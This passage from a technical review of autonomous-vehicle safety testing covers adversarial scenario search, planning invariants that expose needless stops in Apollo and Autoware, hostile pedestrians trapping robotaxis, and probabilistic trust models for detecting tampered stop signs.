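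That seems plausible but optimistic, because 5% is a small error for someone working pedals by feel, and a person would also misjudge when to begin and how far away to be. The average also doesn't show whether every attack works a quarter of the time or a quarter of the attacks work every time. Only in the second case could an adversary rely on an attack, by choosing one that always works.

### Why the cars failed

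The researchers traced 13 of the 28 groups to blocked vision. In one case, the hostile car hid a bend from openpilot for about a second. Because openpilot used only a short history of camera frames, it drove straight on, mounted the pavement and hit a wall. A human driver would probably have seen the bend earlier and remembered it. Large vehicles block more of the view. Trucks caused 33 of the 40 FollowCar violations in the simpler set-up, but only 19 of 78 in the busier one.

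Another ten groups came from errors in perception, a category in which Song and colleagues include prediction. In one of these, a police car was standing in Autoware's path. Autoware stopped for it when there was no hostile driver. When a hostile driver faked a lane change nearby, Autoware predicted that he would turn right, then applied this prediction to the police car as he passed it. Autoware drove into the police car because it predicted that the car would move away.

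Only five groups, all in Autoware, were faults in the planner itself. Three of these came from a misconfigured parameter, whose default value of zero stopped the planner from adding a point at which to slow down. When the team changed the value to 3 and replayed an attack that had caused a crash, the car avoided the collision.

An evaluator who tests a protected decision therefore shouldn't assume that the planner caused a failure. For 23 of the 28 groups, the planner was the wrong part of the system to fix, although a more cautious planner might have reduced the harm.

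### A violation is not yet a crash

The car in the earlier example had a time to collision of 3 seconds against a threshold of 3.5. If the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, the tested car closes 8 metres while reacting and another 4 while braking to match speeds, which leaves 12 metres to spare. If the vehicle ahead instead brakes equally hard just as the tested car starts to react, it stops within 9 metres. The tested car then has 33 metres to stop but needs 45, so it crashes. Falling below the threshold therefore warns of what could happen if the other driver made the situation worse.

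In ACERO's results, however, all 240 violations of the time-to-collision missions ended in a collision, which is surprising given how much room the threshold leaves. Perhaps the cars mostly failed to brake at all, which would fit the root causes, or the count leaves out violations from which the car recovered. By contrast, 91 of the 101 StayLane violations caused no collision.

The simulated cars also had no automatic emergency braking, a separate system that brakes when it detects an imminent collision. Song and colleagues accept that it might have prevented some of the crashes. They add that the test protocol for such systems covers only forward collisions, that the systems often miss pedestrians and cyclists, and that a sudden stop can cause a crash from behind. These are fair points, but most cars on sale have automatic emergency braking, so an evaluator should repeat the successful attacks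 with it switched on.

### Relaxing the constraints

When Song and colleagues switched the constraints off, the hostile car and the tested car collided in 24 of 100 cases for FollowCar and 27 of 100 for ReactLC. With the constraints on, the violation rates for these missions in similar traffic were 8% and 8.4%. The rates rose because the hostile driver could now ram the tested car, not because the planner had become worse.

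Later work has run into the same problem. According to *KG-ASG* (2026), an unconstrained search can score false successes through off-road driving, abnormal acceleration or several vehicles colliding with the tested car at once. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to invent road users who deliberately break traffic rules, then moved the surrounding vehicles to block the tested car's view and escape routes. Three planners trained by trial and error crashed in 82% of these scenes on average. This figure can't be compared with ACERO's 4.9% because the adversaries are too different. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) criticizes searching for collisions alone because it mixes avoidable crashes with unavoidable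 ones. A later section discusses whether a careful driver would have avoided the crash.

Constraints on the adversary can also change which conditions look dangerous. In the line of cars that Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues studied, the hostile driver had to make the others eventually crash while always keeping a safe distance himself. At gaps of 2 to 4 metres, one braking pattern failed in at least 96 of 100 attempts because the car behind ran into him. Most of the successful attacks with fixed patterns came at gaps of 5 to 7 metres. The shorter gaps would also be dangerous if the adversary didn't mind being hit.

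The men who stopped the Waymo in May did not care about looking innocent, and ACERO's constraints would have excluded someone like them who had a car. It is sensible to test both adversaries and report the results separately. An evaluator can also lift only the 60% limit on braking, to include drivers who slam on their brakes but still exclude those who ram the test vehicle.

### Newer software and end-to-end planners

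ACERO attacked openpilot 0.8.6 and Autoware 1.14.0, which date from around 2021. There is little comparable evidence on current versions. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a study of memory faults in openpilot, still used version 0.8.9. In their follow-on project, Celik and colleagues built a new link between openpilot and CARLA, but their reported results for the new search method come from a grid puzzle, a statistical toy problem and a simulated robot arm. *Txt2Sce* (2025) tested Autoware with scripted vehicles rather than a search. Scenes with two scripted vehicles produced 62.5% of the collisions, although there were about half as many such scenes as scenes with one.

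More recent work tests end-to-end planners, in which a learned network goes from camera images to a trajectory. *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) generated video of aggressive driving and fed it to four such planners. The share of planned trajectories that hit something rose from 0.1–0.3% on ordinary driving to 1.0–7.1%. Every scene had a solution, because the hostile vehicle's planned path could not collide with anything and Xu and colleagues discarded any scene in which the tested car's originally recorded route was no longer safe. In one failure, the planner UniAD predicted that a vehicle on its right would turn right, but the vehicle was overtaking.

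These tests were open-loop: the planner proposed a path, but the path did not affect what it saw next. In a closed-loop test, the car follows its plan and the scene changes in response. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that training on scenes in the style of *Challenger* gave DiffusionDrive its best collision score on the open-loop *Challenger* test. But in closed-loop tests, DiffusionDrive crashed in 38.8% of runs after this training, slightly more than the 37.5% before it.

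In *Driving in Corner Case*, Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) ran closed-loop tests of two end-to-end planners, UniAD and VAD, on 500 segments of real traffic. Adding a hostile vehicle reduced UniAD's completion rate from 87% to 40% and VAD's from 81% to 41%. The hostile vehicle took paths that were plausible, smooth and likely to cause an early collision, but it didn't have to obey the law or avoid damage to itself. Both planners failed on more than one segment in eight even without an adversary, so they are a poor guide to what a robotaxi would do.

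Training on dangerous scenes seems to help some planners. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) cut SparseDrive's closed-loop collision rate on the NeuroNCAP benchmark from 52.7% to 28.2%, but UniAD improved only modestly despite substantial open-loop gains. *Model-Aware Generation* reports a fall from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive on the same benchmark. The two studies must have used different set-ups, since SparseDrive's collision rates before this training were so far apart, and only the before-and-after comparisons within each study are very informative.

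None of these studies tested a commercial robotaxi. Celik and colleagues recommend closed-track trials with human drivers as adversaries. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a safer intermediate step, in which a real car drives among simulated vehicles that adapt their hostile manoeuvres to how the car behaves.

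## Testing whether the vehicle can be made to stop without good reason

A car that never moves passes almost every test for crashes, so an evaluator also has to protect the decision to keep driving. An unnecessary stop can cause a collision. In *Demo*, a short companion to *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues show a simulated car braking sharply on a motorway exit because of objects beside the road and being hit from behind. Stopped cars can also block traffic without any adversary. Barmann quotes a letter from San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, complaining that on 4 July autonomous vehicles "became immobilized in travel lanes" and brought traffic to a standstill.

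It is harder to specify this decision than to specify avoiding a crash. A simulator can detect a crash by checking whether two outlines overlap, but a stop may be right or wrong, and the tester has to decide whether there was a good reason for it. Wan and colleagues start from a formula that looks trivial:

IsSafeToDrive → ¬Stop

The arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". The planner's output shows whether the car stopped. Whether it was safe to drive on is harder to determine, because no standard lists all the scenes in which it is safe. The tester can't rely on the planner's own assessment, because that is what the test checks.

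A time limit is the simplest way around the problem. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests Apollo's planner and counts staying still beyond a set time as one of the hazards. It found 520 hazardous behaviours of all kinds in 20,635 test cases, with 15 root causes. A time limit requires no judgement about the scene, but it would also fail a car that was rightly waiting for a person directly in front of it.

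Another approach is to grade caution on a scale. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) counts collisions and sorts the remaining cases into five grades, from aggressive to ultra-conservative. One vehicle overreacted in 81% of cases when another vehicle cut in. In 71% of cases, it waited several seconds after a pedestrian or cyclist had finished crossing at a crosswalk. A test that recorded only collisions would have missed both behaviours. But somebody has to choose the boundaries between grades. One of the tests, for example, counts a car as conservative if it leaves more than 8 metres of clearance.

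### The planning invariant

Wan and colleagues describe situations in which hardly anyone would defend a stop, and require the planner to keep going in those, rather than trying to define safety in general. Each such rule, which they call a planning invariant, specifies a planning scenario, constraints on the surrounding objects, and the desired behaviour. The planner must produce that behaviour in that scenario whenever all the objects satisfy the constraints.

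For lane following, the desired behaviour is to keep driving, and the rule is:

(for every object x in O: StaticCons(x) ∧ VehicleCons(x) ∧ PedestrianCons(x)) → ¬Stop

O is the set of objects around the car, and ∧ means "and". Each constraint restricts only one type of object.

| Constraint | Type of object | What the object must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| StaticCons | Boxes, parked bicycles and the like | Every corner of its outline is more than half a lane width from the centre of the nearest lane |
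| VehicleCons | Vehicles | It stays in the car's lane, a safe distance behind and no faster than the car, or it stays in another lane |
| PedestrianCons | Pedestrians | They stand off the road, or they follow a path that never touches a lane and leads away from it |

In a lane 2.7 metres wide, each edge is 1.35 metres from the centre. A box whose nearest corner is 1.40 metres from the centre satisfies the constraint, so the car must drive on. If the corner is 1.30 metres from the centre, the box is 5 centimetres inside the lane. This makes the condition on the left of the arrow false, so the car can stop or drive on without breaking the rule.

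Most drivers would pass that second box without hesitating, so the invariant fails to flag some needless stops. Wan and colleagues accept this because they want every violation to be a clear fault. They derived the constraints from ordinary driving norms, including the rule that a vehicle should never block the normal and reasonable movement of traffic.

The formulas still need checking before anyone reuses them. The one for walking pedestrians uses a number that is positive when a person walks towards the lane, negative when walking away from it and zero when walking parallel to it. The formula requires this number to be below zero. Taken literally, that excludes people walking along the pavement parallel to the road, although the study's own tests include them. An evaluator who wants to cover them should allow zero as well.

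### An empty lane that counts as blocked

The clearest fault in the study is in Apollo 5.0. To decide whether a lane is passable, Apollo starts with the lane's left and right boundaries. It adds a 0.4-metre buffer to each nearby static object, and if the buffer reaches into the lane, Apollo moves the boundary inwards to the buffer's edge. If the remaining width is less than the car's width, which Apollo takes to be 2.11 metres, Apollo treats the lane as blocked.

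Suppose the lane is 2.7 metres wide, the minimum for an urban lane, with a cardboard box just outside each edge. The two buffers take up 0.8 metres, which leaves 1.9 metres. This is less than 2.11 metres, so Apollo treats the lane as blocked although there is nothing in it. On a single-lane road, the car stops permanently.

The fault disappears when the lane is at least 2.11 + 0.8 = 2.91 metres wide. In a 3-metre lane, the same boxes leave 2.2 metres and the car drives through. It also drives through a 2.7-metre lane with only one box, because 2.3 metres remain. A tester who used only 3-metre lanes, or only one object at a time, would have missed this fault.

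Apollo's caution is partly justified. A car 2.11 metres wide in the middle of a 2.7-metre lane has just under 30 centimetres to spare on each side. Many drivers would slow down there, but waiting forever is a mistake. If the buffer on each side shrank from 0.4 metres at normal speed to 0.25 at walking pace, the car would have 2.2 metres of usable width at the lower speed and could creep through.

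Autoware has the same weakness, although its code is quite different. Its buffer is 1.2 metres, and Wan and colleagues calculate that the fault affects single-lane roads up to 4.35 metres wide. An ordinary motorway lane is about 3.6 metres wide, so an evaluator would not need an unusually narrow road to find the fault.

### How PlanFuzz searches

Wan and colleagues found these faults with PlanFuzz, a tool that searches for violations of planning invariants. It starts from a simulated drive in which everyone behaves normally and adds objects around the car at random. If an object breaks the constraints, PlanFuzz moves it to a position that satisfies them. The planner receives the objects' true positions and sizes directly, so a perception error cannot cause the stop.

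PlanFuzz next measures how close the planner came to stopping in each scene, then repeatedly keeps and modifies the scenes that came closest. The search ends after 100 rounds without improvement. In the Apollo example, a scene with 2.5 metres of usable lane is 0.39 metres above the width at which the planner would stop, and one with 2.2 metres is 0.09 metres above it. The planner decides to drive in both scenes, but the second is a better starting point for the next round. The full score combines many such comparisons and counts how many steps in the code separate each one from the stop decision.

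The team tested three planner implementations: Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware 1.14.0. They used eight driving scenarios, with five simulated drives in each. The scenarios covered lane following on single-lane and multi-lane roads, changing lanes, borrowing the oncoming lane to pass an obstruction, parking, and three types of junction. Each planning decision in a drive served as a separate starting point. The paper's evaluation section gives the total number of starting points as 28,789, but its introduction gives 11,912.

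PlanFuzz found nine faults, and a manual check found no false alarms among them.

| Scenario | Software | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | Apollo | Static objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Lane change | Apollo | Vehicle following behind | The car never changes lane or reaches its destination |
| Borrowing the oncoming lane | Apollo | Vehicle or object in front of the obstruction | Permanent stop |
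| Borrowing the oncoming lane | Apollo | Static objects off the road | Permanent stop |
| Junction with traffic lights | Apollo | Pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Junction with traffic lights | Apollo | Pedestrian leaving the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Junction with a stop sign | Apollo | Bicycles parked off the road | Permanent stop |
| Lane following | Autoware | Static objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
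| Lane following | Autoware | Vehicles moving in other lanes | Emergency stop |

All seven Apollo faults were in both versions, and the team confirmed that they were also in 6.0, the latest version at the time. Autoware has only two entries in the table, partly because the team tested it only on lane following, so the table is not evidence that Autoware is the better planner.

### Three faults in a complete simulation

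The rest of the system might correct a planner's bad decision, so Wan and colleagues recreated three of the faults by running the complete driving software in a simulator. They ran these tests more than ten times.

In the first, Autoware stopped about 10 metres before two boxes that were well clear of the lane, and it was still there roughly 30 minutes later. The team then drove a real Lincoln past a box and a bin in a car park, in a marked lane 3.5 metres wide, and fed the recorded lidar data to Autoware. The planner's decision was to stop in every frame. A person drove the car throughout for safety, so the test confirms the decision on real sensor data but doesn't show a real car stopping.

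The second case was a junction with a stop sign on every approach. Apollo keeps a list of vehicles and bicycles that arrived first, and waits for them to leave. It counted anything within 5 metres of a lane, so it added bicycles parked off the road to the list and waited for them indefinitely.

In the third, Apollo gave up a lane change because another vehicle was close behind it in its own lane. Apollo treats a vehicle as occupying the target lane if any part of it is within 2.5 metres of that lane's centre. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the follower is 2.11 metres wide, then even when the follower drives exactly in the middle of its own lane, its nearest side is 3.5 − 1.055 = 2.445 metres from the centre of the next one, so it counts as being in a lane it hasn't touched. Wan and colleagues describe the follower as tailgating, which is awkward because their own constraint requires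 a safe following distance, but a tailgater in the car's own lane is still a poor reason to avoid an empty one.

### How much the guidance helps, and who can use it

The full version of PlanFuzz took an average of 46 seconds to find each fault. The average rose to 208 seconds when the team replaced the guidance with random sampling, and to 165 seconds when they removed the step that corrects the objects' positions and movements. A general-purpose fuzzer, which feeds software random variations of valid input, found none of the nine faults in 24 hours.

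Guidance cut the search for the Apollo lane fault from 1,278 seconds to 165, and this one case dominates the average. For the other eight faults together, it made the search only about 2.4 times faster. The comparison also favours PlanFuzz because every run began from a scene in which the full tool had already found a fault.

The guidance needs the planner's source code, and someone has to mark where the code decides to stop, which took an author who knew the code less than an hour. The results are mildly encouraging for an outside evaluator without the code, because random sampling, with the objects kept in lawful positions, still found all nine faults, and the slowest took about 21 minutes on average. The evaluator would still need a robotaxi company to provide a way to feed scenes into the planner, and would have no list of promising scenes to start from.

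PlanFuzz doesn't change the road, so it can miss a fault that appears only on a layout absent from the original drives. It also reports individual scenes that cause a stop, not the full range of positions that would. Someone had to read the code and do the arithmetic to find that the critical lane width is 2.91 metres.

### Why the faults are hard to fix

Probably only one of the nine was an ordinary programming error, which a patch should fix. When Apollo checked whether an obstacle blocked its view, it failed to reset some values before checking the next one. It could therefore treat two small boxes on opposite sides of the road as one very wide obstacle.

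The other eight came from cautious settings or cautious rules about what others might do. Developers could make these less cautious, but they may have chosen the margins to prevent crashes, and Wan and colleagues warn that reducing them could make the car less safe. They suggest margins that vary with speed, as in the creeping example, but leave the design to future work because the right margin also depends on the vehicle and the road. They also suggest detecting suspicious arrangements of objects, though a detector would also raise false alarms.

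After any fix, the evaluator should rerun the crash tests along with the invariants, because a planner that ignored all static objects would pass the test with the boxes but drive into a parked car.

### When yielding leaves the car trapped

The two kinds of protected decision can contradict each other as written. Suppose the car must never move while anyone is within 1 metre of its path, and a pedestrian is standing half a metre outside a 2.7-metre lane. A car in the middle of the lane would pass about 0.8 metres from him. The distance rule requires it to stop, but the lane-following invariant requires it to drive on because he is off the road, so every planner fails one of the two. The evaluator could limit the invariant to pedestrians at least 0.71 metres from the lane, or relax the distance rule to let the car pass closer at walking pace.

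The street attacks in San Francisco raise a more serious conflict, because anyone who knows that a car will never move near a person can trap it, but letting it move may injure someone.

The main reason for the car to stay still is that a needless wait usually ends, while running someone over may kill them. The person blocking the car may also be a confused pedestrian or someone trying to help, and the car can't reliably tell. Some riders accept this trade-off. Griffith reports that two men stood in front of Amina Green's Waymo in 2024 and harassed her. She felt "like a sitting duck", but still thought the service was safer than ride-hailing, where some of her drivers had watched YouTube while driving.

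The case for moving is that passengers can be hurt too, and locked doors give them little protection against someone breaking the glass. Griffith observes that a taxi driver in the January attack would have driven away. Doug Fulop, one of the passengers, was sure that the man would have broken through a window if he had kept hitting the same one. In the May attack, according to Barmann, the men shattered the windscreen while the rider was sitting in the front passenger seat.

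A predictable car may also invite more interference. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) models encounters as games in which each side chooses whether to go or give way. In one game, a cyclist facing a human driver yields about 94% of the time, even though the driver goes ahead less than 3% of the time. If the vehicle always stops, the cyclist always goes. The figures depend on the payoffs the model assumes, but it is plausible that a small chance of the other side not stopping is enough to make most people careful.

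In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) look for a way to keep some of that deterrent without hurting people. In their model, the vehicle can credibly threaten a very small risk of collision, or a larger risk of coming uncomfortably close. They tried this with a real automated vehicle and human participants, and the model fitted the participants' behaviour well. The results suggest that people were trying to protect their personal space as well as avoid being hit.

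This is promising for ordinary pedestrians who would like to cross first. It is much weaker evidence about attackers, because the participants were under controlled safety conditions and did not want to trap the car, while an attacker who chooses to stand against the bumper evidently doesn't mind being close to the car.

The same difficulty applies to edging forward. At half a metre per second, a car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs only about 13 centimetres to stop. It could creep towards a person and stop short of him, which might persuade a casual troublemaker to step aside. But someone who knows that the car will stop can stay where he is, so the threat works on him only if the car might touch him.

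In a 2018 public consultation, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked when it might be appropriate for an automated vehicle to edge through pedestrians. The commissions called such measures "controversial" and said "we have not yet reached any conclusions", as quoted in London Reconnections' *Law Commission asks if driverless cars can nudge pedestrians (Forbes)*.

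Other remedies don't require making the car less cautious. The 2018 game-theory analysis suggests physical barriers, fines, and removing pedestrians' priority when they cross. Fines might deter someone like the man in Denver, but they do little for a passenger during an attack, and removing priority would burden every pedestrian because of a few. Barmann reports that the rider in May couldn't even sound the horn, which would be cheap to fix.

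Staying still seems the right default when the car could only leave by driving at a person. It is much harder to defend when the car could safely reverse or drive around them, so an evaluator can keep the ban on moving towards people and add a requirement that the car leave by any clear route.

### How much hostility to expect

The planner makes most of its decisions before anyone reaches the vehicle. When a pedestrian stands at the kerb, it has to allow for the possibility that he will step out. Giving that possibility too little weight risks hitting him, but giving it too much lets him hold up the car without leaving the pavement.

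*Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (Zhao and Soatto, 2025) proposes a compromise. Its planner produces candidate plans with different speeds and positions in the lane. A diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic examples step by step, then predicts how the surrounding road users might move. Some predictions are ordinary. For the others, the planner steers the model towards movements that bring the nearest road user close to the car's planned path. It does this separately for each candidate plan, so each is tested against movements meant to disrupt it.

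The planner gives each combination of plan and prediction a cost, which takes account of collisions, progress, comfort, the speed limit and similar matters. It then chooses the plan with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost = (1 − w) × average cost with ordinary predictions + w × average cost with adversarial predictions

The weight w is a design choice, not an estimate of how many people are hostile. Zhao and Soatto set it to 0.8 and used ten predictions per plan, two ordinary and eight adversarial.

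The effect of the weight is easiest to see with made-up penalties. Suppose the car can keep its speed, slow down or stop. The penalty for keeping its speed is 0 if the pedestrian stays on the kerb and 100 if he steps out. The penalty for slowing down is 10 if he stays and 30 if he steps out. The penalty for stopping is 28 either way.

| Weight w | Keep speed | Slow down | Stop | Chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
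| 0 | 0 | 10 | 28 | Keep speed |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12 | 28 | Keep speed |
| 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 28 | Slow down |
| 0.8 | 80 | 26 | 28 | Slow down |
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 28 | Stop |

The planner switches from keeping speed to slowing down at a weight of 0.125, and from slowing down to stopping at 0.9. These thresholds depend on the costs, so an evaluator who knows only the weight can't tell how cautious the planner is. If slowing down cost 40 instead of 30 when the pedestrian stepped out, the car would stop at any weight above 0.6, including 0.8.

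The example also shows why Zhao and Soatto reject planning for the worst case. The highest possible cost is 100 for keeping speed, 30 for slowing down and 28 for stopping, so a worst-case planner always stops, even if the pedestrian has a one in a thousand chance of stepping out. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a common alternative, averages the cost over a chosen share of the worst predictions. It is less extreme but can still give ordinary behaviour little or no weight.

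They also reject hard safety constraints, such as a fixed limit on the probability of collision, because the same limit may be too strict in one situation and too loose in another. That is a reasonable objection to using a constraint to choose among plans, but it doesn't mean an evaluator should stop using fixed limits to judge the result.

### Results with jaywalkers and red lights

Zhao and Soatto tested their planner in closed-loop simulation on three kinds of scenario. In the first, a lone pedestrian either runs across the road or walks across slowly. The second adds several normally driven vehicles, and in the third a vehicle runs a red light. The maximum score is 100, and either an at-fault collision or insufficient progress reduces it to zero.

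| Planner | One jaywalker | Jaywalker with traffic | Red light | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed predictions | 87.1 | 85.5 | 87.2 | 86.6 |
| CVaR | 84.1 | 79.2 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| Collision probability at most 10% | 85.6 | 80.7 | 79.2 | 81.8 |
| Collision probability of zero | 83.6 | 82.4 | 78.7 | 81.6 |
| Ordinary predictions only | 79.6 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| Worst case | 70.5 | 81.3 | 86.5 | 79.4 |

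The mixed planner scores best overall, about 3 points ahead of CVaR. In the red-light scenario it only ties with CVaR, and the two collision limits do no better than ordinary predictions alone. Zhao and Soatto suspect that the limits were too loose to matter, because the plans they excluded already had high expected costs.

With the slow walker, too much caution can cause a crash. The car should speed up slightly and pass before he reaches the lane. If it slows down, it meets him in the lane, when it may be too late to stop. The worst-case planner scored 49.0 with the slow walker, while the mixed planner scored 100. With the runner, the worst-case planner scored 91.9 and the mixed planner 74.2.

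Those averages are less useful against someone who can choose how to cross. An adversary facing the mixed planner would run, so the relevant score with one jaywalker is 74.2. The worst-case planner, which allowed no predicted collisions, scored 74.4 with the runner and 92.8 with the walker, so its weaker score is practically the same. With other traffic present, the mixed planner scored 76.8 with the runner, while the worst-case planner's weaker score was 78.2. The mixed planner is better across the whole set of tests, but these results don't show that it is harder for a deliberate adversary to defeat.

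With one jaywalker, the score rose from 79.6 when hostile predictions had a weight of zero to 83.4 at 0.4 and 87.1 at both 0.6 and 0.8, then fell to 62.1 at a weight of 1. A planner using only hostile predictions did much worse than one using none. Zhao and Soatto compared these weights on one of the benchmarks they used for the main results, so the advantage of 0.8 might be smaller on unfamiliar scenes. The competing planners received only ordinary predictions, so it would be useful to test CVaR with the mixed set.

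None of the scenarios includes a person who simply stands in front of the car. The mixture would probably make no difference in that case, because any plan to drive forward would hit the person under both the ordinary and the adversarial predictions.

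## Modelling a protection and the trust it places in what it sees

Zhao and Soatto's planner hedges against what a pedestrian might do next, but it starts from the perception system's list of objects. If someone has altered a stop sign so that the car fails to recognise it, giving more weight to predictions of hostile behaviour won't make the car stop. A protection against such tampering has to estimate how far the sensors can be trusted, and an evaluator needs to know the assumptions behind that estimate.

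Researchers at MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, proposed writing those assumptions down as a probabilistic trust model, which links threats, protections and valid behaviour (Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence*). Their tool, PARAPET, uses the model to guide a falsification search.

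### The four parts of a trust model

| Part | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial model | The written threat model | Possible disturbances, how likely each one is, and how it would change the sensor readings |
| Protection model | Sensor readings, which a disturbance may have changed | An alert, or corrected readings |
| Trust inference model | The readings and any alert | The probability that the planner's decision will be valid |
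| Assurance metrics | That probability, and the record of the search | A score for each disturbance, and an estimate of how hard it is to find one that works |

The adversarial model expresses the threat model as probabilities and limits. It includes what the adversary knows about both the vehicle and the protection, because an adversary who knows how a tamper detector works can try to stay below its threshold.

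The protection model describes what the protection does to the readings, what it assumes about them beforehand, and how much it can repair. A passive protection looks for evidence of an adversary and raises an alert. An active one changes the readings, for instance by filtering the camera image before it reaches the object detector.

The trust inference model connects doubtful readings to the planner's decision. With the braking figures used earlier, a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 15 metres to stop. If the readings are doubtful when the stop sign is 60 metres away, the car has time to capture many more camera frames before it must brake. At 16 metres it has to decide almost immediately, so the same doubt is much more dangerous.

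The first assurance metric is the objective function that guides the search. The second, covered in a later section, estimates how hard the adversary's task is. It would need measures of search coverage, which Molina-Markham and colleagues left to future work.

In the searches described so far, each run either violated the safety property or didn't. PARAPET instead estimates the probability that a disturbance causes a violation, because a single run can be misleading. Suppose a car misses an altered sign in six runs out of ten, but also misses the unaltered sign in five out of ten because the sun is low. The alteration made little difference, but a tester who saw one failure might blame it. In PARAPET, a disturbance counts as a counterexample only when its probability of causing a violation exceeds a level the tester has chosen.

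### From a prior to a posterior

The inference uses Bayes' rule, which combines a prior and a likelihood to produce a posterior. The prior is the probability of tampering before the car observes the sign. The likelihood is the probability of the observations if a given explanation, such as tampering or an intact sign, is true. The posterior is the probability of tampering given the observations.

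Here is an example with invented figures. Someone has tampered with one stop sign in 10,000. The car runs two detectors on every camera frame, and they disagree in 5% of frames at an intact sign and in 50% at a tampered one. Each frame is independent of the others.

Out of a million signs, 100 are tampered and 999,900 are intact. The probability of three disagreements in a row at an intact sign is 0.05³, or 0.0125%, which gives about 125 intact signs. At a tampered sign it is 0.5³, or 12.5%, which gives 12.5 tampered signs. Tampered signs therefore make up 12.5 of the 137.5 signs with three disagreements, so the posterior probability that such a sign is tampered is about 9%.

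After five disagreements in a row, the same arithmetic leaves about 0.3 intact signs and 3.1 tampered ones, and the posterior is about 91%.

Using odds is quicker. A disagreement is ten times as likely under tampering, so each one multiplies the odds of tampering by ten. The odds start at 1 to 9,999 and reach about 1 to 10 after three disagreements, roughly even after four, and 10 to 1 after five. Each agreement lowers the odds, multiplying them by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. If three agreements follow the five disagreements, the posterior falls from 91% to 59%.

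### Writing the assumptions as a program

Real trust models have far more quantities, so Molina-Markham and colleagues write them as generative programs, which make random choices as they run and produce simulated observations. The team suggests languages such as Gen (Cusumano-Towner, Saad and colleagues, 2018).

A generative program for the stop sign would first choose whether the sign is intact or tampered with, giving tampering a 1 in 10,000 chance. It would then choose, for each frame, whether the detectors disagree, with a 50% chance if the sign is tampered with and 5% if it is intact. A trace is the record of all the choices in one run. A million runs would produce counts close to those in the example.

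To condition the program on observations, the tester fixes the frame results at what the car recorded and leaves the other choices open. An inference algorithm then looks for traces that fit those results. The posterior probability of tampering is the share of these traces that include tampering, with each trace weighted by its probability. Simple arithmetic is enough for this program, but larger ones usually need an algorithm that samples traces and approximates the posterior.

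Cusumano-Towner and colleagues illustrate the method by fitting a straight line to data that includes outliers. Their program samples a slope, an intercept, a noise level and a share of outliers, then labels each point as ordinary or an outlier. Ordinary points fall near the line, while outliers come from a very wide distribution unrelated to it. With the data fixed, inference recovers the line and flags the outliers. The team wrote three inference algorithms for this model that differed in speed and accuracy, so an evaluator should ask which model and which algorithm produced a posterior.

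MITRE's stop-sign protection treats tampering much as that program treats outliers. It combines two camera-based detectors with satellite positioning and a map of where stop signs should be. The team used 45 simulated drives without an adversary to estimate how the detectors' results normally correlate. When an adversary is present, MITRE's program assumes that every degree of correlation is equally likely, which is reasonable because nobody knows what the tampering will do. The protection raises an alert if the traces that fit the readings are ones in which an adversary may be present.

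### False alerts and missed signs

A protection that alerts only after five disagreements in five frames will miss nearly all the tampering, even though a posterior of 91% seems a much better reason for an alert than one of 9%. The table shows the results of several alert rules per million signs, using the same invented figures.

| When the protection raises an alert | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
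|---|---|---|---|
| 3 disagreements in 3 frames | 125 | 12.5 | 9% |
| 5 disagreements in 5 frames | 0.3 | 3.1 | 91% |
| 3 in a row at any point in 20 frames | 2,140 | 79 | 4% |
| 5 in a row at any point in 20 frames | 4.8 | 25 | 84% |
| 8 or more in total in 20 frames | 2.9 | 87 | 97% |

With only five frames, the stricter rule misses 97 of the 100 tampered signs. Watching for longer catches more of them, but also makes it more likely that an intact sign will produce a run of disagreements by chance.

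The last rule does best because it counts every frame instead of waiting for a run. The posterior passes 50% at eight disagreements out of 20, rising from 19% at seven to 82% at eight. The disadvantage is the delay, since 20 frames at ten per second take two seconds, during which a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 20 metres.

The harm done by a false alert depends on what the car does next. In the MITRE study, the correct response is to alert the driver and switch off automated driving, which starts a transition to a minimal risk condition. A robotaxi has no driver to alert, so it would probably slow down or stop. An adversary who wants to hold up traffic may try to set off the protection rather than evade it. MITRE's objective function counts a needless alert as a mild success for the adversary, which is sensible if he wants a crash, but it should count as a full success if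 he wants to hold up traffic.

### Frames that repeat each other

The most doubtful assumption in the example is that the frames are independent. Two frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so if glare on the sign causes a detector to make an error in one frame, the detector will probably make an error in the next frame too.

Suppose the chance that one disagreement follows another is 60% at an intact sign and 80% at a tampered one, while the overall disagreement rates are still 5% and 50%. Five disagreements in a row then have a probability of 0.05 × 0.6⁴, or 0.65%, at an intact sign and 0.5 × 0.8⁴, or 20.5%, at a tampered one. Per million signs, this gives about 6,480 false alerts and 20 true ones. The correct posterior probability of tampering is 0.3%, but a protection that assumes independence would still calculate 91%.

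In the extreme case, where all five frames are copies of the first, they are worth one disagreement and the posterior is only 0.1%.

An evaluator can test this assumption without an adversary by recording the detectors' results at 10,000 intact signs and counting how often the first five frames all disagree. The expected number is 0.003 if the frames are independent, but 65 with the correlation above. The developer can then use frames further apart, or add to the program a random choice for a condition, such as glare, that lasts for several frames.

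### Earlier work on satellite positioning

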